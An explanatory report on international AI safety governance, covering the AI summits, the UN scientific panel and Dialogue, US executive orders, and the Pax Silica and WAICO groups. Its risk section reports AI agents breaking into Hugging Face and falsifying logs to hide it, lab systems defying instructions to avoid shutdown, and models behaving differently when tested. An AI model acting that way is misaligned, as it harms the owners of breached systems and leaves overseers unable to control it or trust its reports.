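# International AI safety governance: which countries and firms take part, and where the United States, China and the Gulf states diverge

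## What international AI safety governance consists of

International AI safety governance consists of the agreements, laws, institutions and promises through which governments and companies try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No single treaty or agency covers the field. States meet at summits and in United Nations bodies, join competing membership groups and pass laws at home. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line to discuss dangerous AI incidents. Companies publish their own safety rules and sign pledges, sometimes at a government's invitation.

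The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument. Most are at the corporate level, they fit together poorly, and the panel found little evidence about whether they work. The panel's experts come from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and about thirty other countries, and all serve in a personal capacity.

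### Frontier models

Most of this activity concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. A model is a very large mathematical function. Developers set its numbers, called weights or parameters, by training it on large amounts of text, images and code, then refine the model on particular tasks. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, whereas a narrow system does a single job, such as reading mammograms. Many developers now build agents on top of their models. An agent plans a series of steps and carries them out using tools, such as a web browser, with little or no human supervision.

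"Frontier" describes a model relative to others of its time, so this year's frontier models will be ordinary next year even though they will be no less capable. Any rule about frontier models therefore needs a way of deciding which models count. The US government uses a classified process to designate "covered frontier models" (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

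How a developer releases a model also affects how well it can prevent misuse. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so users can keep their data at home and no foreign supplier can switch the model off. But the United Nations panel notes that the developer loses almost all ability to prevent misuse, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. Governments therefore cannot rely on developers to police the users of open-weight models.

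### The risks governments discuss

Four dangers come up repeatedly: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, loss of human control, and military use. The evidence for them differs widely in kind.

Among the risks of AI, cyberattack has the best-documented example. A model that can find flaws in software can help engineers repair them or criminals exploit them. The United Nations panel cites the generation of models that culminated in Mythos, from the US company Anthropic. Within a few weeks of testing, such models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and allowed a remote attacker to crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025; with the help of advanced models,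 they fixed 423 in April 2026. The models' developers restricted access to a selected group of organisations because an attacker with the same tool would have found the same flaws.

The panel's evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes from studies rather than an actual attack. Governments worry that a private person with little training could use a model to develop a dangerous pathogen and start a pandemic. According to the panel, studies show that AI is steadily lowering the expertise this requires. The panel also lists the subject among its evidence gaps, because the size of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood. As a result, governments are arguing over how much to spend on prevention without knowing how likely such a pandemic is.

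Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Until recently the evidence came mainly from laboratories, where AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Sceptics could reply that experimenters had built the situations to produce that result. A case outside the laboratory came in July 2026. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters account relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data. Both episodes also count as cyberattacks, and the two categories will often overlap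 because an agent that escapes supervision does its damage by ordinary means.

Unlike the other three, military use is something governments intend. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Tanner and colleagues report that it ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. It also told agencies to end their contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, so a company can lose government business because of its safety rules. The General Assembly resolution that created the UN panel limits the panel's work to the non-military domain.

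### Kinds of instrument

Governments and companies have responded to these risks with measures that differ greatly in how binding they are. It is useful to compare them by who made each commitment and who could enforce it.

A treaty binds states under international law once they have ratified it and it has entered into force. In July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai.

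Domestic law binds people and firms within a state's jurisdiction, and courts and regulators enforce it. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which also covers foreign companies because it applies to what they sell in the EU.

A political declaration commits governments publicly and in writing, but no court can enforce it. The member states of Pax Silica, a US-led group on supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI, signed such a declaration.

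A company pledge is a voluntary commitment by a private firm. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models.

A bilateral channel is an arrangement between two governments to talk, and it may not commit them to anything more. One example is the US–China line for AI incidents, which the public knows about largely from officials' accounts.

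An American executive order binds the agencies of the executive branch but may impose no obligations on companies. For example, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, sets up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing or permit scheme.

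Voluntary pledges matter as well as treaties and statutes. Legislators can postpone a law, as the EU did in 2026 when it deferred the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. A pledge can also acquire some legal weight later. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments may over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. Law and pledges still differ greatly when a company stops complying, because a company that breaks the AI Act has to deal with a regulator, while abandoning a pledge risks embarrassment.

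### Why a few actors matter most

Most governments could sign any of these instruments without much effect on frontier AI, because they don't build the models or host the data centres that train and run them. The scarce input is compute, the processing power of the chips in those data centres. According to the United Nations panel, 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025 was in the United States, 15% was in China, and 10% was in all other countries combined.

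These figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses a dataset of 500 machines covering 2019 to 2025. The shares are based on where machines are located, so an American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would count towards the rest of the world. The figures are also ageing, because Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. At that pace, it would have doubled more than twice between March 2025 and December 2026. The exact percentages may well have changed, but a five-to-one lead is large enough to withstand considerable change.

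The United States also leads in the number of notable AI models, though by a smaller margin. Its institutions produced 59 in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. Private firms produced 91% of the total. A handful of companies therefore largely decide what safeguards to use and when a model is fit for release, which is why their executives now attend meetings of heads of government.

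The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, with a single company holding 80% or more of the world market at several steps. ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs the chips that AI developers use. A government with authority over one of these companies can influence who gets to build frontier AI. The United States does this by requiring a government export licence for sales of advanced chips to certain foreign buyers.

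The European Union contributes a large regulated market. Companies that want European customers have to meet European requirements, and providers of high-risk systems there will have to report serious incidents. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, describes the EU as asserting state control through regulation while facing private power concentrated in a few mostly American firms. According to the study, China also exercises strong control, but over firms that the state has effectively subordinated to its own objectives. The study describes US federal policy as moving closer to the Chinese model since 2025, as Washington asserts influence over the whole chain of AI technology in the name of winning a race.

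The United Kingdom's particular strength is its expertise in testing AI models, though it lacks a market like the EU's and companies like America's. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines advanced models and studies their risks. Few states have a comparable body, and the United Nations panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model. CERRE places the United Kingdom among the "middle powers", alongside Canada, Japan and Singapore, which favour international harmonisation and non-binding rules.

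The Gulf states, above all the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, bring capital, energy and sites, which American companies want because AI supercomputers are expensive and use a lot of power. In March 2025 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It held 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 households. Pilz and colleagues found that the cost and power needs of leading AI supercomputers were doubling every year. The Gulf states do not have the chips, however, and need Washington's permission to get them.

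### What "super intelligence" means in American documents

Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The term can be confused with "superintelligence", which researchers use for a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans at every conceivable task. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, called the change an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

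The change became official on 29 September 2026 with Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs executive agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, under which the new term covers "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing section of the US Code. That section describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, a description that fits a film-recommendation service about as well as a frontier model.

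Arnold & Porter explain that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition. That definition might be broader or narrower than the current one, and only Congress could enact it.

US official texts issued after 29 September use "super intelligence" for what earlier texts, such as Executive Order 14409 from June, call "artificial intelligence". The two terms mean the same thing unless a text says otherwise. The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*) and the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China both take their names from this usage, and neither name implies that machines have surpassed people. Outside the executive branch, "superintelligence" can still mean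 AI that surpasses people. Senator Bernie Sanders uses it in this sense in a bill to ban its development, which is mentioned in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

### Membership, promises and disagreement

Membership in international AI safety arrangements is mostly public, although it changes from month to month. Members' promises are harder to compare, since one government's promise may be a statute and another's a remark to reporters. Many of the disagreements between members are about scope and verification.

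Scope is the range of risks, systems, uses and actors that an agreement covers. The UN panel considers children's safety, jobs and the survival of minority languages as well as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, and excludes only military uses of AI. Executive Order 14409 deals with the security of a small class of frontier models. Two governments can both say they support "AI safety" while having almost none of the same problems in mind.

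Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It is difficult even inside one country. Government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel, and some models may detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Verification is harder still between rivals, because a state might have to prove its compliance by letting foreign inspectors examine the companies and data centres on which it believes its security depends.

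## Global summits and the United Nations: who attends and what is agreed

Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted a global AI summit since 2023. Each summit ended in texts that are not legally binding, so a signature mainly shows which description of the problem a government would publicly accept. In 2025 the United Nations opened a separate process in which every member state can take part, whereas summit hosts choose whom to invite.

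### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, mainly those with more advanced AI capabilities, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The summit's aims, as stated on the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* page, were to consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development", and to discuss how governments could work together to reduce them.

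*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. These governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that people do not understand well enough to control.

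The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in their own countries, while accepting that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and law. Under the declaration, developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which includes testing, and the governments encourage them to be open about their plans. The declaration does not oblige a company to hand a model to anyone. CSIS, in *The AI Seoul Summit*, describes it as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing, which is stronger than the actual wording.

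A smaller group discussed testing again on the second day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It does not list China or any of the Gulf states. China therefore helped to state the dangers of AI at Bletchley, but took no part in the leaders' discussion of how governments and companies should test for them.

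The summit also led to new institutions. The United States and the United Kingdom announced AI safety institutes, and the participants set up a group of international experts to report on the science of frontier AI. The participants planned to meet every six months but soon fell behind that schedule.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. The hosts again divided participants into an inner and an outer group. CSIS reports that they used the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

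Leaders and ministers produced separate texts, which appear together in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders' declaration lists the same ten countries, plus the European Union, that had discussed testing at Bletchley. These include the United States and the United Kingdom, but not China or the Gulf states. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to a longer statement. The UAE and Saudi Arabia joined this one but China did not, although Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, lists China among the countries that attended the ministers' session.

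The ministers' statement describes severe risk more precisely than any other text from the four summits. Ministers named two capabilities that could make a model severely dangerous. One is the ability to give non-state actors meaningful help in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France.

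At the Seoul summit, leaders signed a statement of intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. Under the statement, cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building tests jointly. Japan, South Korea and Canada had already announced their own institutes. Companies made separate safety pledges at the summit.

The Seoul summit also widened the agenda. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea wanted the summits to cover innovation and "inclusivity", meaning a fair distribution of AI's benefits, and the leaders' declaration included both alongside safety. Critics complained that the extra subjects diluted the focus on safety that had made Bletchley distinctive. CSIS thought this criticism had some merit but judged the growth in safety institutes a substantial result. Both judgements seem partly right, because the Seoul texts are more exact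 about danger than the Bletchley text but also contain the subjects that later dominated the summits.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and made it far larger. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. CSIS says President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI. France used the occasion to announce more than €109 billion of investment.

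The final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and sustainable development. Its signatories announced a platform for "public interest" AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on work. In a short paragraph on safety, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

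The Canadian page lists 60 signatories to the statement: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The list includes China and the UAE but not the United States, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia. Israel, the Philippines and Türkiye, which all attended the Bletchley summit, are also missing. CSIS counted 61 signatories, possibly because another government signed after the Canadian list was compiled.

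A British government spokesperson said Britain refused to sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government also said that it agreed with much of the text, had signed other agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, and was not following Washington. Some observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. A trade association for British AI companies welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

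The American reasons are less certain because the US government declined to give any, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS heard that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, treats the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit is better evidence of the administration's views, though it did not explain the refusal. He said he had not come to talk about AI safety and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. He offered to work with partners, but not with authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship and surveillance.

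China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. According to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, he offered Chinese cooperation on keeping AI secure and on sharing advances in the technology, to build "a community with a shared future for mankind". China gave up little by signing a statement about access and inclusion, and the American refusal to sign made China look more cooperative than it otherwise might have.

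The Paris summit disappointed people who had welcomed Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Researchers still discussed loss of human control at side events, and the first International AI Safety Report, produced by the expert group set up at Bletchley, had come out a week earlier. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits and would rather concentrate on existing efforts such as the planned UN panel.

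### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, the first in the series to be held in the Global South. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter report, puts attendance in the hundreds of thousands, with representatives of more than 100 countries. The leaders of Brazil, France and Spain attended, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States. One participant told the newsletter that Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

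Several news organisations correctly reported that the United States and China had endorsed the summit's declaration. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists both as endorsers, along with the European Union, the United Kingdom, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine. Press totals differ because governments kept joining. On 22 February The National (2026), an Emirati newspaper, counted 86 countries and two international organisations. The ministry's list has 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions.

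The declaration's wording helps explain why so many rivals could agree to it. It has seven themes, including affordable access to AI, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the governments "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The theme closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", under which the governments recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They also recognise a shared online collection of technical tools and benchmarks. The text does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier", and it does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control.

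Fortune (2026) reported that some of those hoping for a real shift in global governance left with mixed feelings after a week that brought substantial investment but few binding commitments. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi text, but this is weak evidence that they are converging on safety. A government could have endorsed it without changing its position, whether it opposed all regulation of frontier models or wanted strict regulation.

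Several developments between Bletchley and New Delhi help explain the change of subject. The United States had a new administration that wanted rapid adoption. Each host after Britain also had its own priorities; France, for example, promoted investment, and India promoted a larger role for developing countries. The mix of countries attending changed too. A meeting of 30 countries with relatively advanced AI can spend two days on how frontier models behave, but most of the governments that came to Paris and New Delhi have no frontier models, and whether their citizens can get access to AI at all is a more immediate question for them.

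### The next hosts

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. President Guy Parmelin offered to host it while in New Delhi, and NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* gives the two priorities as AI that brings prosperity to everyone and AI that is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The word "safe" thus returns to the programme, though as a priority rather than a commitment. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the European physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, the event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government says that sponsors will not have undue influence.

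The UAE will co-chair the Geneva summit and then host the 2028 summit, as the Emirati newspaper Aletihad announced in *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). The hosts of the 2023 and 2024 summits left the UAE out of the leaders' sessions. As a host, it will be able to influence the guest list and the agenda, through which earlier hosts changed the series most.

### The United Nations panel

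The UN's process began with the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital cooperation that member states adopted in 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly followed it with resolution 79/325, which set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and Tanner and colleagues say the selection ranged across 140 countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Members serve in a personal capacity, so an American or Chinese expert who agrees with a finding does not commit their government to it.

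The preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots' sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and severe harm to users' mental health. This breadth suits an organisation with 193 members, but it means that frontier models are only one of many subjects.

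The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work on evidence. They have a good case, because experts from rival countries are more likely to agree on how fast a capability is growing than on what to forbid. But the panel also argues that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. If that is right, someone has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable before governments intervene, and the panel has left that decision to them.

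Some researchers doubt that the panel is independent. On 8 July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published an article in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, with a headline stating that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". The co-chairs' restraint does not by itself answer this criticism, because a panel can avoid giving advice and still depend on others for its members, budget or choice of questions.

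### The first Global Dialogue

All 193 member states had a place at the first session of the Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to include all of them alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the session. It followed six months of consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked capacity-building first in these submissions, while most other groups ranked safety first.

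The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global governance system and warned against letting the world "vibe-code" its future, a reference to programmers who accept whatever code an AI produces. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, proposed a pledge on child safety, and asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. These proposals do not bind any state.

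The American and European statements had little in common. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The United States had sent its vice president to Paris and the head of that office to New Delhi, so sending a senior adviser suggests that it gave the UN meeting less weight. Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Switzerland's environment minister, Albert Rösti, wanted people at the centre of AI governance and a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

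The same week, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, held its annual AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. There, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China had been outside the leaders' talks on testing at both Bletchley and Seoul, and one of its own institutions was now proposing a forum for such talks. The ITU also convened a new commission of about 44 heads of government, UN officials and company executives. Its priority is access for the 2.2 billion people still offline.

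Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised in August 2026 had mixed opinions of the Dialogue. Several thought it had gone fairly well, and some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the talk abstract and could not see what would come next. Chatham House, the London think tank, objects that the UN cannot override its members on technology and, because it works by consensus, risks settling on whatever the least willing government will accept. It thinks durable governance may emerge only after a crisis, but accepts that such meetings signal a willingness to talk.

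The panel has a three-year mandate, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when members will also review the Global Digital Compact. Unless the Assembly authorises more sessions, the panel could go on producing reports after the forum for discussing them has closed.

### The G7

The G7 is a closed group of seven rich democracies, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The European Union also takes part, but China and the Gulf states are not members. The group's main work on AI safety is the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI and a framework for reporting how they follow it.

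The G7 updated this reporting framework for frontier developers in May 2026, but the texts from the leaders' summit in Évian, France, on 15 to 17 June did not mention the process. The leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which calls for a safer digital space for minors, with age-appropriate chatbots and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, partly over a working lunch with AI executives. France invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners.

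### Attendance and signatures

Whether a government attended a summit does not reliably show whether it signed the resulting text. China attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul without signing its statement, then endorsed the New Delhi declaration after hardly appearing at the summit. The United States sent its vice president to Paris but did not sign. None of these texts is legally binding. In the table, "signed" means that a government's name appears on the official text.

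| Forum | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | UAE and Saudi Arabia signed |
| Bletchley leaders' session on testing, November 2023 | Took part | Not included | Took part | Took part | Not included |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 21 May 2024 | Signed | Not included | Signed | Signed | Not included |
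| Seoul ministers' statement, 22 May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed | UAE and Saudi Arabia signed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed | Attended, did not sign | UAE signed; Saudi Arabia not on the early list |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | UAE and Saudi Arabia signed |
| G7 summit at Évian, June 2026 | Member | Not a member | Takes part | Member | Not members |
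| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Took part, at working level | Took part | Gave a statement; not a UN member state | Took part | UAE and Saudi Arabia took part |

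## Two membership groups: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States and China have each founded an AI group that other governments can join. The US-led Pax Silica deals with AI supply chains. The China-founded World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the broader aim of promoting AI cooperation and governance. By November 2026, Pax Silica had about 25 signatories and WAICO had 38 founding members. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have signed both founding texts.

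### The Pax Silica Declaration

Pax Silica began with a declaration in Washington in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Pax Silica*, a report by the South Korean public broadcaster KBS World, states that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, although some accounts include them among the original signatories. Both signed later.

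The declaration is not legally binding, and its wording is mild. Signatories "encourage" partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models, according to the text reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. They intend to cooperate on investment security and against unfair trade practices. They also promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, which is probably the main attraction for a country that makes no chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that this promise did not yet have licensing requirements attached. The declaration itself does not grant export licences.

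The *Pax Silica Declaration* has softened since December. The version on the Lithuanian government's website leaves out a tribute to President Trump and all references to "countries or entities of concern". "Coercive dependencies" have become "excessive dependencies", and "state-backed overcapacity" has become "overcapacity". These changes probably make it easier for governments that trade heavily with China to sign. The US government seems content with the changes, since the declaration it signed in San Francisco in November 2026 uses the softer phrases.

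### How Pax Silica grew

A government joins Pax Silica by signing its declaration, which refers to "trusted partners" without defining them or setting conditions for entry. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs the initiative. During his tour of the Middle East in January 2026, Qatar signed on 12 January and the UAE on 14 January, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*. Helberg claimed that putting Israel and Qatar in one framework would speed up diplomatic normalisation between them. He said talks with Saudi Arabia were in their "early stages".

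India signed in February. Sweden had joined by May, when its foreign minister mentioned its membership in a speech. *Pax Silica*, a mailing-list post that copies a State Department transcript, quotes the speech.

The second Pax Silica summit took place in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues name ten new partners. Five are Latin American (Panama, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Chile and Argentina), and the others are Kazakhstan, the European Union and three EU members (Germany, the Netherlands and Greece). That brought the total to 24. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate joint statement. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

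Reports of a much larger membership confuse the Pax Silica declaration with another text from the same summit, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. The United States and 34 other countries signed the joint statement, but some of them have not joined Pax Silica. For example, Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that Bahrain signed the joint statement, but Bahrain is not among the known signatories of the declaration.

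The joint statement is more about regulation than supply chains. *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. Signatories therefore endorse part of the Trump administration's domestic approach, although the statement doesn't stop them from passing stricter laws.

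### Money and projects

Pax Silica shows little sign of having a common budget. In January 2026 a British MP asked whether his government would fund it. The Foreign Office replied that Britain had signed the declaration but that "no financial contribution has been made", as quoted in a hostile article on a left-wing site, *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage* (Howell, 2026).

On 1 July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds left over from an American programme to support the chip industry. Tanner and colleagues describe the plan as a digital platform to record the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through customs. It starts with a pilot in Panama's ports.

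In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an article for the think tank ORF America, Bean also mentions a training programme with Stanford University and a planned industrial park in the Philippines. A proposed investment fund would draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. When Bean wrote, after the June summit, no one had announced a public-private partnership to carry out these plans.

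### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members (the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the UAE) signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow a week later, according to Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*.

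The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes two kinds of asset that the signatories regard as a shared responsibility. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. They qualify if "hostile actors" would gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories, by stealing or acquiring them. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, communications, energy systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

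The declaration does not specify what a member must do if another member fails to protect these assets. It provides for working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. Outlook India reports that the signatories also agreed to draw up a joint list of technologies that need protection from China's influence. The published text contains no such agreement and does not name China, so the working groups will probably have to write any such list.

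### WAICO's treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. No country publicly announced that it would join until July 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN Secretary-General present.

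WAICO's legal form is more ambitious than Pax Silica's. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's summary of the agreement does not mention governing organs, voting rules, a budget or specific duties for members. Those details will determine how much influence a small state has beside China.

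A country joins by signing the agreement and, if its own procedures require it, ratifying it. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a notice from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. These eight brought the total to 37. By November, Chinese officials were speaking of 38 founding members.

EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported on 10 November that China was the first of WAICO's founders to approve the agreement, through the standing committee of its legislature. WAICO therefore has a treaty, unlike Pax Silica, but none of its other founders had approved it at that point.

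### The two lists compared

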